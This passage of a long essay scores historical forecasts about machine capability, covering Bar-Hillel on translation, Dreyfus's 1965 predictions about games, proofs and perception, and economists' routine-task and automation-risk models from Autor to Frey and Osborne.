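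Sources disagree about how much damage the report did. Muehlhauser (2016) quotes a leading AI textbook's claim that the government then cancelled all its funding for translation projects. Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, agrees that substantial American funding stopped for about twenty years. But he shows that the University of Texas project ran until 1975, and that several others, including Georgetown's, had lost their funding before the committee reported. He also thinks the committee's figure of $20 million spent on machine translation was too high, and suggests $12 or 13 million.

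A forecast of failure can cause that failure if it ends the funding, which matters when scoring the forecast. But European, Soviet and Japanese groups kept working, and none of them produced high-quality automatic translation of general text in the following decades, so a shortage of money was probably not the main obstacle.

### Writing the encyclopedia by hand

In 1984 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat started Cyc, an attempt to build something like the universal encyclopedia. Its staff wrote common sense into a computer as statements in formal logic, for instance that a person who is asleep is not reading, and a separate program combined the statements to draw conclusions. Lenat hoped that with enough of these statements, Cyc could learn the rest by itself from ordinary text. In 1986 he estimated that the job would take about 250,000 rules and 350 person-years.

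Cyc eventually held more than 2 million facts and 24 million rules and assertions, according to Asia Times. That is roughly a hundred times the original estimate. In a 2025 history of the project, the writer Yuxi Liu put the cost at about $200 million and 2,000 person-years. Companies and government agencies paid for some narrow uses of Cyc, but it never learned freely from books, and nobody built a good general translator on it.

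Bar-Hillel was therefore right about the encyclopedia his colleagues had in mind, which people would have to write. Forty years is a fair trial.

### Getting the knowledge from text

The first real progress came from dropping the attempt to write things down. Around 1990 researchers at IBM took the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which exist in both English and French, and had a computer estimate from them how often each word or phrase corresponds to another. To translate an English sentence *e*, the program looks for the French sentence *f* with the highest value of

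P(*f*) × P(*e* | *f*)

where P(*f*) is how likely *f* is as a piece of French, and P(*e* | *f*) is how likely *e* is as its English counterpart. Suppose "pen" is the English for *stylo* (a writing pen) 80 per cent of the time and for *parc* (a playpen, but much more often a park) 2 per cent of the time. Then *parc* wins only if it makes the French sentence more than forty times as likely as *stylo* does. It might, because French writers rarely put boxes inside pens. But the program would be relying on all the sentences about things in parks, and it would be right by luck.

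This method, called statistical machine translation, used counts instead of knowledge. Bar-Hillel had warned in 1960 against letting a machine decide on frequencies alone, because it would produce smooth text that hid its mistakes. Counting nevertheless worked better than rules for many kinds of text, and Prószéky, in *Almost fifty years after the (first?) ALPAC report*, dates the change to the 1990s, when large collections of text became available. However, the programs typically translated a word based on the few words next to it, so they could not take into account John's toy box, mentioned two sentences earlier.

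Neural translation, which Google adopted in 2016, replaced the counts with a trained network. The network turns each word into a list of numbers and adjusts the list according to the rest of the sentence, so "pen" near "toys" gets different numbers from "pen" near "ink". The translations became far more fluent. In 2018 Microsoft reported that its system matched human translators on Chinese news. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk then showed professional translators whole documents instead of single sentences, and the translators' preference for the human versions became stronger. These systems still mostly translated one sentence at a time and learned only from texts that somebody had already translated.

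Large language models removed both limits. They take in whole documents, and developers train them on trillions of words of varied text. Centrone, Perini Brogi and Reifberger (2024), in *Machine Translation*, describe the central mechanism, called attention. The network gives each word three sets of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It compares the query for "pen" with the keys of the other words, turns the matches into weights, and uses the weights to average the values. In this way, "toy box" can change how the network treats "pen" even when they are several sentences apart.

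Attention only supplies the context. The network learns about sizes in training, when it has to predict the next word of many stories, catalogues and manuals. It predicts better if its numbers capture which things fit inside which, so training adjusts them in that direction without anyone having to state these facts. Taube also overlooked the possibility of formalising a procedure for learning instead of the rules of translation, which is what engineers did.

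Weaver and Bar-Hillel were both partly right. The words around "pen" are not enough for a machine that has processed no other text, but a machine trained on a large part of what people have written can use them much as a reader does. Bar-Hillel's 1953 forecast also looks good. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion adjustable numbers, all learned, which take up 2.8 trillion bits at 16 bits each.

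### How good the translations are now

Current language models translate the pen sentence correctly. That is weak evidence, because the sentence appears in many histories of the subject and the models were probably trained on some of them. New sentences of the same type make a better test, and researchers have written large sets of them, known as Winograd schemas.

Ordinary translation gives broader evidence. As late as 2024, Centrone and colleagues reported that dedicated translation systems often beat ChatGPT on short and medium-length texts. In February 2025 Deutsch and colleagues at Google compared language models with commercial translation services in 55 languages and dialects, and a language model came first in every one. They scored the output with automatic measures, which are less reliable than human judges. Later that year the organisers of the field's main annual contest began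 choosing difficult texts on purpose, and called their report *Time to Stop Evaluating on Easy Test Sets*. The strongest models of December 2026 are well ahead of any tested in these comparisons.

Literature was still a clear weakness in 2025. Zhang, Zhao and Eger found that professional translators preferred published human translations of literary passages to the best language model's in about 94 per cent of cases. The models' translations were more literal and less varied. Languages with little written text are another weakness, as one would expect if the knowledge comes from reading. MIT Technology Review reported in September 2025 that people who didn't speak Greenlandic had filled the Greenlandic Wikipedia with machine translations, and that one article gave Canada a population of 41.

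Bar-Hillel feared this kind of mistake most because the prose containing it sounds confident. He called such output low quality "in a misleading and soothing disguise". A reader who doesn't know the original language still has no easy way to find these mistakes.

### Scoring the two premises

The premise that translation requires knowledge of the world was probably right for general text, but it failed for weather forecasts, which a narrow program translated well. Programs without such knowledge translated general text poorly for decades, and quality rose as systems gained more of what readers know. That improvement doesn't prove the premise, because the later systems were also larger and processed more of each document.

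Bar-Hillel required only that the relative sizes of boxes and pens be "at the disposal" of the machine. A language model meets that requirement if it can correctly answer whether a toy box fits into a fountain pen, and can choose the right word in a sentence nobody has written before. Somebody could object that the model has only statistics about words, not knowledge, and therefore refutes the premise that translation requires knowledge of the world. But Bar-Hillel's argument depends on knowledge only in the weaker sense above, and whatever else the model may lack doesn't affect the translation.

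The 1953 version of the duration premise, a forecast for the near future, held for the stated reason. The 1960 version, with its "altogether", failed for widely written languages because machines became more general, although that took about sixty years, longer than a translator's career. The 1962 claim about learning machines did worst, since learning is the approach that succeeded. Bar-Hillel did limit this claim to learning machines that were known then or foreseeable on known principles. But one of the devices he named as too primitive to extrapolate from was the perceptron, an early neural network and a direct ancestor of the systems that now translate. He was right that no machine would learn a language from as little as a child hears, but he didn't consider what would happen if a machine read a million times more.

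The literary results don't show that his 1962 claim was right, because he made it even for scientific and technical writing and said he wasn't qualified to discuss literary translation.

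## What did Hubert Dreyfus predict in 1965, and how do his predictions score?

In 1965 Hubert Dreyfus, who taught philosophy at MIT, quoted Bar-Hillel's story of Little John's toy box at length and extended his argument about translation to games, problem solving and perception. Dreyfus called his paper *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* because he thought AI researchers were making the same mistake as the alchemists. Alchemists had distilled quicksilver from what seemed to be dirt, he wrote, and this early success kept them trying to turn lead into gold for several hundred years.

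Dreyfus began with a 1957 talk in which Herbert Simon made four predictions for the next ten years. Dreyfus was writing two years before the deadline, so he could report only on progress so far, but all four predictions are now easy to score.

| Simon's prediction | By 1967 | Later |
|---|---|---|
| A digital computer will be world chess champion, unless the rules bar it | Failed. The best program was a weak tournament player | IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 |
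| A computer will discover and prove an important new theorem | Failed | In 1996 a program proved the Robbins conjecture, a problem in algebra from the 1930s |
| A computer will write music that critics accept as having considerable aesthetic value | Failed | In 1997 an audience in Oregon took a piece by David Cope's program for real Bach |
| Most theories in psychology will be programs, or qualitative statements about programs | Failed, though many psychologists had begun to describe the mind as processing information | Still untrue of most theories |

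Dreyfus could foresee much of this. A chess program by Simon and his colleagues Allen Newell and J. C. Shaw had lost in 35 moves to a ten-year-old beginner. Dreyfus also found that Pappus, around AD 300, had proved one of the most elementary theorems in Euclid the same way a geometry program later did. The cyberneticist Ross Ashby had praised the program for finding a proof that he thought the greatest mathematicians had missed for two thousand years.

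Simon's prediction about a theorem probably came closest to coming true. *What Computers Can't Do* (Dreyfus, 1972) described a program that had helped to solve an open problem in lattice theory, a branch of algebra. But Simon had expected the computer to make the discovery itself, and this program worked with a mathematician who chose its starting formulas and deleted distracting ones.

Simon's wrong predictions for 1967 are weak evidence about what computers would do in 1997 or 2026. Dreyfus had to explain what caused the difficulties to show that they would last.

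### What programs lacked

His reason was that people process information in ways that a digital computer cannot. He described three.

"Fringe consciousness" is awareness of things outside the centre of attention, such as a ticking clot that you notice only when it stops. Dreyfus found an example in a transcript of a chess player thinking aloud. The player first notices that an enemy rook has no defender, and only then works through possible moves one by one. Dreyfus called this second step "counting out" and thought programs could do nothing else. But the player could hardly have found the rook by counting out, since Simon's own group estimated that people consider fewer than a hundred positions per move. If the player had counted unconsciously, Dreyfus asked, why did he switch to slow, conscious counting as soon as he spotted the rook?

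People can also tell which parts of a problem are essential. Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote a program called the General Problem Solver, which compares its current position with its goal and looks for a step that reduces the difference. To help it plan in logic problems, they sorted the twelve permitted operations into eight essential and four inessential. Dreyfus pointed out that they did the sorting themselves, before the programming started, and he thought the sorting was the part that took intelligence.

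The last ability is tolerance of ambiguity. "Stand near me" means one thing to a child in a crowd and another to a fellow scientist at a bomb test, where a mile away might count as near. Even in context the phrase stays vague, but people make it only as precise as they need to. Dreyfus thought a computer would have to remove all the ambiguity before it could start.

Dreyfus combined these in an example about betting on horse races. He conceded that a machine given each horse's age, jockey and past results might bet better than an average handicapper. But a horse may be allergic to goldenrod, or the jockey may have just had a fight with the owner, and sometimes such a fact decides the race. He argued that a machine could never finish checking every fact that might matter, and that if it left some out, it would sometimes do worse than an intelligent person, who keeps all these possibilities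 at the fringe of consciousness.

Seymour Papert, a mathematician who worked on AI at MIT, wrote a long and angry reply, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968). He pointed out that people leave facts out too, and that anyone who isn't superhumanly well informed will sometimes do worse than somebody else. He also accused Dreyfus of using two standards. When Dreyfus argued that machines cannot be intelligent, he used "intelligent" to mean never missing anything, but when he criticised actual research, he used it to mean able to do what ordinary people can do.

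Papert was right about this, and betting on horses turned out to be a poor example for Dreyfus. From the 1980s, the gambler William Benter made a fortune in Hong Kong with a statistical model of horse races. In a 1994 paper, he explained that the model predicted better when he combined its estimates with the public betting odds. The model had no record of something like the jockey's fight and still relied on people to hear about it, but if enough of them did, the odds on his horse would get longer and change the combined estimate.

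### Four areas of intelligent activity

Dreyfus didn't think that computers were useless. He sorted intelligent activities into four areas and said how far programs could go in each, which makes his paper much easier to score than most criticism of AI. In substance, his table looks like this:

| Area | Games | Problems | Language and proof | Patterns | Can a computer do it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
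| Association | Naming a country that starts with the last letter of the previous one | Mazes, by trial and error | Word-by-word translation | Rigid patterns | Yes |
| Simple formal | Nim, checkers | Simple combinations | Proofs where a mechanical method exists | A typed page | Yes |
| Complex formal | Chess, Go | Complex combinations | Proofs where no mechanical method exists | Complex patterns in noise | Only to a small extent |
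| Non-formal | Riddles | Problems without a given structure | Translating natural language | Varied and distorted patterns | No |

The two areas marked "yes" have held up well. In 2007 a Canadian team solved checkers, showing that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. Dreyfus was, if anything, too cautious about reading print. He wrote that machines able to read books and journals were over the horizon, and that the horizon was receding, but Ray Kurzweil's machine read printed books aloud in 1976.

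### Chess and Go

Dreyfus wrote in 1965 that no chess program could play "even amateur chess". Two years later Papert arranged for him to play against a program by Richard Greenblatt, an MIT programmer, and Dreyfus lost. When a newsletter printed the game beside his sentence, he protested that he had only been describing existing programs, which would make his sentence a gap premise and not a prediction. But the same paper concluded that the boundary of what programs could do was probably near, and the state of chess programs was some of his main evidence. Papert argued that if Greenblatt's program was within that boundary, then a "near" boundary still allowed programs to beat most people, and if it was beyond the boundary, then Dreyfus's way of locating boundaries didn't work.

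In the 1972 book, Dreyfus replied that the program had stopped improving and was at best a class C amateur. He expected chess programs to stall because they could only count out positions, and the number of positions grows exponentially with the number of moves ahead. Papert took 30 as a plausible average number of legal moves in a chess position and 7 in a checkers position. At those averages, looking six moves ahead, counting each player's moves separately, means examining 30⁶ (729 million) sequences in chess and 7⁶ (about 118,000) in checkers. Looking twelve moves ahead in chess means examining about 5 × 10¹⁷ sequences, which would take a machine that examined 200 million positions a second about 84 years for a single move.

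Programmers already knew how to avoid most of this work, using a method called alpha-beta pruning. Suppose a program has found a move that wins a pawn. It tries another move and finds a reply that would cost it a knight. It can reject that move without checking the other replies, because the opponent needs only one good reply. This shortcut never makes the program's choice worse. If the program always happens to check the best moves first, it examines about 2 × 30⁶ positions instead of 30¹², and the same machine finishes in seven seconds.

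Dreyfus had objected that every known shortcut either discards some good moves or leaves the exponential growth in place. This shortcut leaves the growth exponential but halves the exponent. Dreyfus's decisive mistake about chess was to ignore differences of scale. Papert complained that he never considered how large or fast a computer was, and that his theory had no number between "twenty" and "enormous".

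Deep Blue beat Kasparov in May 1997 by three and a half games to two and a half, examining roughly 200 million positions a second. IBM's engineers had built it for chess and it could do nothing else, so a machine without generality proved Dreyfus's prediction wrong. The win still came thirty years later than Simon had expected. The chess master David Levy made a more accurate forecast than either Dreyfus or Simon. In 1968 he bet several AI researchers that no program would beat him in a match within ten years, and he won the bet in 1978.

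Dreyfus also wrote that "there will always be games that people can win and machines cannot". The last person to beat a chess program under tournament conditions was probably the grandmaster Ruslan Ponomariov, who beat Fritz in 2005.

Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, made a bolder version of the same mistake in his book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979). He guessed that no program that only played chess would ever beat everyone. Any program that could would have general intelligence, he thought, and might answer an invitation to play with "No, I'm bored with chess. Let's talk about poetry." This is a requirement premise, and Deep Blue refuted it. When Deep Blue won its first game against Kasparov in 1996, Hofstadter told the New York Times that he used to think chess required thought and now realised that it didn't. Machines that could talk about poetry arrived later, but they were poor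 at chess at first. When general language models played each other in a public tournament in August 2025, they were far weaker than dedicated chess programs.

Go has about 250 legal moves in a typical position, and Deep Blue's method works poorly on it. AlphaGo, built by the company DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one in March 2016. It used two neural networks trained on games, one to suggest promising moves and another to estimate who was winning, and it counted out only the lines that the networks selected. During an earlier match it examined thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had. Dreyfus had written in his table that chess and Go take "global intuition and detailed counting out", which is a fair description of AlphaGo.

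AlphaGo therefore supports part of his argument. Using something that functions like fringe consciousness seems to be the best way to play both Go and chess. DeepMind's later program AlphaZero, which taught itself both games, beat a leading conventional chess program while examining about a thousandth as many positions. Dreyfus was wrong that a digital computer couldn't have this ability. He was also wrong to treat it as part of a general human way of dealing with the world, because AlphaGo had it only for Go.

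Machines' skill at Go also has odd gaps. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, won 14 of 15 games against one of the best Go programs by slowly surrounding a large group of its stones while making distracting moves elsewhere on the board. Human players would easily have noticed the danger. So, at least until recently, people could still win some games of Go against machines.

### Proofs, combinations and noise

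For proofs, Dreyfus drew the line between areas of mathematics that have a mechanical method for deciding whether a statement is provable and areas that don't. Papert replied to arguments of this kind that people don't have such a method either. A mathematician may look for a proof and fail to find one, and so may a program.

A narrow program could solve an open mathematical problem. In 1996, William McCune's theorem prover proved the Robbins conjecture by combining equations for about eight days. But over the next quarter of a century, programs settled few open problems that mathematicians cared about, so anyone scoring Dreyfus in 2020 would have judged him mostly right in this cell.

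By the end of 2026 this prediction was clearly wrong. Retraction Watch reported in October that OpenAI had posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems, and had withdrawn three of the manuscripts a day later because of a sign error. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026), the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. The model therefore solved or made progress on about one in eleven, without being rebuilt for each problem. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), djbinder on LessWrong looked at the hundred open problems that papers mention most often. Mathematicians and machines had resolved 32 of them in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results, which was more than from 1992 to 2025 combined.

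djbinder found that among the top three hundred problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the results people had found over the past decade. If the machines were just counting out on a huge scale, as a defender of Dreyfus might suspect, one would expect them to be best at finding counterexamples, since a program can find those by trying one case after another. This isn't conclusive, because a program can also search for proofs, but it fits better with machines having acquired some sense of which ideas are promising. Dreyfus's prediction about proofs failed because machines became more general, which took about sixty years.

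Narrow programs succeeded at the other two complex formal activities much earlier. A standard example of a complex combination is finding the shortest route through a set of places. In 2006 a program found a route through 85,900 points on a computer chip and proved that no shorter one exists.

The phone service Shazam has recognised patterns in noise since 2002, by identifying songs played in loud bars. It picks out the strongest peaks in the sound and looks up pairs of them in an index of millions of recordings. Dreyfus had argued that a machine would get lost in long lists of traits. Papert replied that Dreyfus wrote as if a program could search a list only item by item. An index makes an item-by-item search unnecessary, much as alphabetical order lets a reader find a word in a dictionary without reading every entry before it.

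### Everyday activity

Dreyfus was most confident about the non-formal area, where he wrote "None" under "kinds of program". This prediction held much longer than his view of chess, mostly for the reason he gave. Translation is one example, as Bar-Hillel had expected.

Distorted patterns are another case. Around 2000, websites began to ask visitors to type out warped letters to prove that they weren't programs. This worked only because Dreyfus was still right that people could ignore the warping as inessential and programs couldn't. In 2014 Google reported that a neural network could read the hardest of these puzzles with 99.8 per cent accuracy. Programs also got better at recognizing photographs. In a yearly contest to name the main object in a picture, with five guesses allowed, the winning program's error rate was about 26 per cent in 2011, 15 per cent in 2012 and under 4 per cent in 2015.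 A trained person got about 5 per cent wrong.

These narrow networks could recognize distorted patterns without broad generality, but they needed the specific ability that Dreyfus named. Nobody wrote down which features of a letter are essential. The networks learned to respond to those features from millions of examples, and Dreyfus had said that people learn this kind of skill from examples, without rules.

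The best early result on riddles came from Watson, a system IBM spent years building for the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, where it beat two champions in 2011. Today's language models can answer newly written riddles and do thousands of other tasks.

Language models also deal with problems that come without a structure. If a user says only that her household budget never adds up at the end of the month, a model will prompt her for the figures, work out which ones matter and usually find the mistake. Dreyfus thought that structuring a vague problem depends on human needs, such as a feeling that something is wrong. The user still supplies that feeling, but the model structures the problem. So his prediction failed for these activities too, because machines became more general. He also put people's everyday physical activities in this area, and those have been much harder for machines.

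### Which computers did he mean?

These scores are based on the assumption that Dreyfus was talking about all digital computers. Muehlhauser, however, thinks that by "digital computer" Dreyfus usually meant one programmed with the symbolic methods of the 1960s, and that other people used the term just as loosely.

One of these was Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. In 1961 he suggested that pattern recognition and translation "may require a different type of computer than any we have today". Large groups of its components would do each job together, and no single component would have an easily described job. The computer would naturally work with patterns and vague similarities. Shannon wondered whether engineers could build one from the tiny components he expected within a decade.

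This describes a neural network very well. But a neural network is usually a new type of program rather than a new type of computer, and it runs on an ordinary digital computer that only manipulates numbers very quickly. Shannon had allowed for this, because he also said that a computer with enough memory can in principle imitate any machine that someone can describe in full detail.

Dreyfus quoted Shannon with approval but stated his own conclusions without Shannon's "may". He wrote that progress in the harder areas "must await computers of an entirely different sort", and that in the long run researchers should think about "non-digital automata". In a 1967 article that Papert quotes, he said that intelligent behaviour "cannot be exhibited by a certain kind of computer: the digital computer".

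He had also agreed that a digital computer could work without symbolic rules by simulating the brain, solving the equations that describe the brain's physics and chemistry. He ruled this out as impractical because nobody knew the equations and solving even the simplest of them would take far too long. He overlooked a third possibility, a network that resembles the brain only loosely and learns its task from examples. The perceptron, a network of this kind, was already several years old, but his paper doesn't discuss it.

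Dreyfus was more careful in his 1972 book, where he limited some claims to "presently conceivable techniques" and left open whether a computer could start out like a child and learn, although he doubted it. In a 1988 essay, *Making a Mind versus Modeling the Brain*, he and his brother Stuart argued that neural networks deserved a chance. They warned that a network might learn quite different lessons from its examples than people do, unless it shared our needs and had a body like ours. Most neural networks ran on digital computers by then, so he had in effect given up his claim that the machine itself was the obstacle.

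A fair score uses the 1965 wording, under which the claim covers all digital computers and has failed. Muehlhauser's reading makes Dreyfus's prediction look much better for everyday activity, where symbolic programs never became good, but not for chess. Deep Blue was a digital computer following rules and evaluations that people had largely written, exactly the kind of program Dreyfus expected to stall.

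### Was he a good forecaster?

Muehlhauser nevertheless judges that Dreyfus's criticism of 1960s AI was largely correct, and "for roughly the right reasons". Armstrong and colleagues call his predictions astoundingly prescient for 1965, especially for an outsider who contradicted nearly all the experts. They think his main fault was pushing his predictions to extremes and not foreseeing that researchers would find new methods. They also credit him with seeing that decent chess programs were a long way off. That seems too generous, since a chess program beat him within two years.

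Both assessments predate large language models and mostly concern the gap premise. Dreyfus described what programs lacked more accurately than their programmers did. He was much less reliable on how long they would lack it, and his argument there was weak. He inferred that the boundary was near from a slowdown over about five years, on computers with a tiny fraction of a modern phone's power.

Dreyfus said which activities programs would manage and which they wouldn't, and for several decades his ranking of the four areas was roughly right. He deserves more credit for this than somebody who always answers "no" when asked whether machines will soon do something. That person would also have an excellent record, but only because progress was slow.

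He also advised that, until somebody invented a different kind of machine, researchers should combine people's ability to find what matters with the computer's ability to count. A chess player who could call on a machine to count out the moves, he wrote, "would be a formidable opponent". That claim held up for longer than his view of chess programs. In 2005 two amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament against grandmasters who also had computers. Since then the programs have become so strong that a human partner can add very little. In top-level correspondence chess, where players may use programs, almost every game now ends in a draw.

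## Did the economists' line between routine and non-routine work hold?

Dreyfus argued in 1965 that a digital computer can do only what people first spell out for it. Around 2000, three American economists based a theory about jobs and wages on nearly the same limit. They wanted to explain why firms that bought computers also employed more college graduates. Other economists had documented this pattern in many countries but had not explained what computers did that made graduates more useful.

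Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, broke jobs down into tasks and asked which ones a computer could do. They called a task routine if a machine could do it by following explicit programmed rules, and non-routine if nobody understood its rules well enough to program them. Monitoring the temperature on a steel finishing line is a routine task. They applied the philosopher Michael Polanyi's 1966 observation that "we can know more than we can tell" to everyday skills. Most adults can drive through city traffic or read a scrawled cheque, but they can't explain how in enough detail for a programmer to write the rules.

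| | Routine tasks | Non-routine tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Information work | Record-keeping, calculation, repetitive customer service. Computers replace people | Medical diagnosis, legal writing, persuading, managing. Computers make people more productive |
| Manual work | Sorting, repetitive assembly. Computers replace people | Cleaning, truck driving. Computers make little difference |

The economists expressed the argument in one equation:

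*Q* = (*R* + *C*)¹⁻ᵝ × *N*ᵝ

*Q* is output, *R* is routine work by people, *C* is routine work by computers, *N* is non-routine work, and β is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much non-routine work matters. Adding *R* and *C* means computers can replace people one for one in routine work, so no firm will pay a person more for it than a computer would cost. Non-routine work multiplies routine work, so it is worth more when there is more routine work to go with it. For example, a lawyer can argue a case better when a computer has searched earlier judgments for her. If β is one half and the price of computers halves, the pay for a given amount of routine work also halves. Firms then use four times as much routine work for each unit of non-routine work, and the pay for non-routine work doubles.

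This gives people who do non-routine work a reason to welcome better computers, but only while *C* stays inside the brackets, meaning that computers can't do that work themselves. If they could, their price would cap the pay for it too, just as the falling rent on machines capped the pay of the clerks in the freight office.

### What the model explained

The claim that computers take over routine tasks could easily have been circular, since the economists defined routine tasks as those that rule-following machines can do. They needed a measure of routine work that didn't depend on what computers had already replaced, so they used ratings from the Dictionary of Occupational Titles. Government examiners had visited workplaces and rated thousands of occupations for it, mainly to help place job seekers. For routine mental work, the economists used the rating of how far a job requires people to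 work to set limits and standards. For routine manual work, they used the rating of finger dexterity, which is a rough measure because non-routine jobs such as surgery also require it.

They then combined the ratings with data on who held which job between 1960 and 1998. On a scale where the average worker's job scored 50 in 1960, analytic work rose to about 59 by 1998, and interactive work, such as managing people, rose to 62. Routine mental work rose to about 53 by 1970 and then fell to 44. The timing suggests that computers contributed. The industries that would later computerise fastest were not clearly moving away from routine work faster than others in the 1960s, but they were by the 1980s and 1990s. Autor and colleagues estimated that their model explained 60 per cent of the shift in demand towards college graduates between 1970 and 1998.

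Almost half of that effect came from changes within occupations that kept the same name. Levy and Murnane (2013), in *Dancing with Robots*, illustrate this with two editions of a government careers handbook. In 1976 secretaries relieved their employers of "routine duties", which mostly meant typing and filing. By 2000 many were training new staff and doing research on the internet.

The model explained less about manual work. Jobs that need good coordination of eye, hand and foot became relatively less common in every decade, including the 1960s, when few firms had computers. The economists had expected computers to make little difference to such jobs, so this decline neither supports nor contradicts their model.

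### How long the line was supposed to last

The 2003 paper limited its claims to current technology. It said that tasks demanding flexibility, creativity and general problem-solving "do not (yet) lend themselves to computerization", and that the need for explicit instructions was a constraint "at present". A footnote mentioned neural networks as a technology under development that had so far played little part in the computer revolution. When the economists first circulated the model in 2001, they had made the stronger claim that computers inherently need an explicit procedure. Computers do need one, but, as with Taube's argument about translation, it can be a procedure for learning the task rather than doing it.

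Levy and Murnane continued the argument in a 2004 book, *The New Division of Labor*, which included a much-quoted claim about how hard it would be for a computer to turn left across traffic. By 2013 they had changed where they drew the line. They still held that a computer can do a task only if rules can describe it, but they now counted both deductive rules, which programmers write out step by step, and inductive rules, which are statistical equations that a computer fits to past cases. The American mortgage company Fannie Mae, for example, used such an equation to estimate how likely a borrower was to default. Routine work now included anything that either kind of rule could describe well.

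A language model is also a set of equations fitted to past cases, though a vastly bigger one. On a literal reading of the 2013 definition, any task a language model can do was routine, and the claim that computers do only routine tasks can't be proved wrong. The examples are much easier to check. Levy and Murnane listed writing a convincing legal brief, diagnosing an illness with strange symptoms and explaining how cells divide as work that would stay largely human. In their view, Amazon gives its customers buttons and boxes because a computer would do a poor job of reading thousands of chatty emails from people ordering a novel. When a user asked Apple's assistant Siri whether a dog can jump over a house, it offered a list of kennels. They explained that engineers didn't yet know how to put enough common sense into software.

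Levy and Murnane's most detailed example was a car whose air conditioning worked on the road but blew warm air at traffic lights. All the standard test results were normal. A technician had to think of everything that might be wrong, including things he would normally take for granted, and eventually found that somebody had reversed the wires to the radiator fan after a crash. Levy and Murnane thought the human mind's strength in such cases was its flexibility. They wrote that the challenge for the foreseeable future was to educate many more young people for the jobs that computers cannot do.

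Autor named the underlying problem "Polanyi's paradox" in a 2014 paper and described two ways round it. Engineers can simplify a machine's surroundings so that it needs less flexibility, as Simon had pointed out in 1960. In some warehouses, for instance, robots carried whole shelves across a floor kept clear of people, and workers at the edge picked out the goods by hand. Engineers can also let a program learn from examples and infer the rules that people follow but cannot state.

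Autor was unsure how far machine learning would go. He noted that a program can learn what chairs usually look like, but people also consider whether somebody could sit on the object. He reported that some computer scientists expected more data and computing power to solve such problems, while others thought that learning programs would be right on average but miss the most important exceptions. He had described the method that would later let machines do work classed as non-routine, but he still expected people to keep their advantage in flexibility, judgment and common sense.

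### Frey and Osborne's 47 per cent

Frey and Osborne, two researchers at Oxford, had already decided in *The Future of Employment* (2013) that the old line was out of date. They expected machines to soon take over legal writing and truck driving, which the 2003 table had both classed as non-routine. They replaced the line with three bottlenecks, abilities that engineers still couldn't build into machines: perception and manipulation, creative intelligence, and social intelligence. According to Osborne's slides, surgeons need a lot of the first, fashion designers the second, and public relations specialists the third.

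To quantify the bottlenecks, they and some machine-learning researchers labelled 70 occupations by hand as automatable or not. O*NET, a government database, supplied ratings of how much each occupation depends on nine abilities and conditions, such as finger dexterity, originality and persuasion. A program learned how the ratings were related to the labels, then estimated a probability of automation for all 702 occupations in the study. About 47 per cent of American workers were in occupations with a probability above 70 per cent.

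Journalists often took the estimate to mean that 47 per cent of jobs would disappear. Frey and Osborne had asked only what machines would be technically able to do, perhaps within a decade or two, and they acknowledged that many other things affect a firm's decision to automate.

The study is famous for its warning about automation, but Frey and Osborne also placed most management, business and finance jobs in the low-risk group because they involve "generalist tasks" that take social intelligence. 80,000 Hours' *Which careers are most likely to be automated?* (2015) quotes the passage. On the same basis, The Conversation's *Machines on the march threaten almost half of modern jobs* (2013) advised people to hone their creative and social skills, and added that it would "mercifully" be quite a while before machines outpaced them there.

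Critics mostly attacked the 70 labels. Frey and Osborne chose occupations they were highly confident about labelling, and thought this reduced the risk of bias. American Action Forum's *Understanding Job Loss Predictions From Artificial Intelligence* replies that people who agree can all be wrong in the same way. It also notes that Frey and Osborne labelled restaurant servers as not automatable, but their program gave that job a 94 per cent chance of automation. In *Behind the headline number*, Coelli and Borland (2019) called the study's predictions "anything but accurate" after six years, and they too put much of the blame on the subjective labels.

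ITIF's *Oops, the Predicted 47 Percent of Job Loss From AI Didn't Happen* (2022) compared the ranking with employment from 2013 to 2021. Employment of insurance underwriters, near the top of the list, grew by 16.4 per cent, while employment of recreational therapists, at the bottom, fell by 8.9 per cent. Occupations with higher risk scores tended to do worse, but the correlation was only 0.26, so the scores account for about 7 per cent of the variation in job growth. In a Bureau of Labor Statistics study, Michael Handel looked at 11 occupations widely believed to be at risk from robots and AI. *AI Hasn't Been So Bad for Jobs* reports that employment in these occupations grew by 13.9 per cent on average between 2008 and 2018, and that the number of interpreters and translators grew by 49.4 per cent, although translation programs improved greatly in those years.

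The ranking still had some value. Broady, Dunson and Barr (2026), in *Rethinking Automation Risk*, found that high-risk and moderate-risk occupations had weaker employment than low-risk ones between 2019 and 2024. But all these tests compare a forecast about machines with data about jobs, and jobs can multiply even as machines take over part of the work, as weavers' jobs did. Testing whether Frey and Osborne were right about the bottlenecks requires looking at what machines can do.

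### Susskind's objection

In *Re-Thinking the Capabilities of Technology in Economics*, the economist Daniel Susskind (2018) collected several tasks that the literature on routine work had placed out of machines' reach and that machines by then seemed to do. He argued that these economists had repeatedly underestimated machines because they judged how hard a task was for a machine by how people do it, an approach he called anthropocentric. If a doctor can't explain how she recognises skin cancer, nobody can copy her rules into a program, but a program may still be able to recognise it using different rules.

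Researchers at Stanford had trained a network on 129,450 images, and it classified skin cancers about as accurately as dermatologists did. Susskind's other example was AlphaGo, which won its second game against Lee Sedol after placing a stone on the fifth line from the edge, a move experts considered terrible at that stage. Autor had explained that learning programs uncover the hidden rules people follow, but Susskind thought AlphaGo had found rules that people didn't follow.

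Some of his other examples are weaker. He points out that a driverless car appeared two years after the 2003 paper said that computers could not readily drive. But the paper was referring to city traffic, and the cars of 2005 drove across an empty desert. When two restaurant chains announced 100,000 tablets for ordering and paying, they replaced part of a waiter's job with a menu of buttons. The 2003 paper had allowed for this kind of change. It described as a fallacy the idea that a computer must reproduce everything a person does, and noted that cash machines had taken over much of a bank teller's work without making polite conversation.

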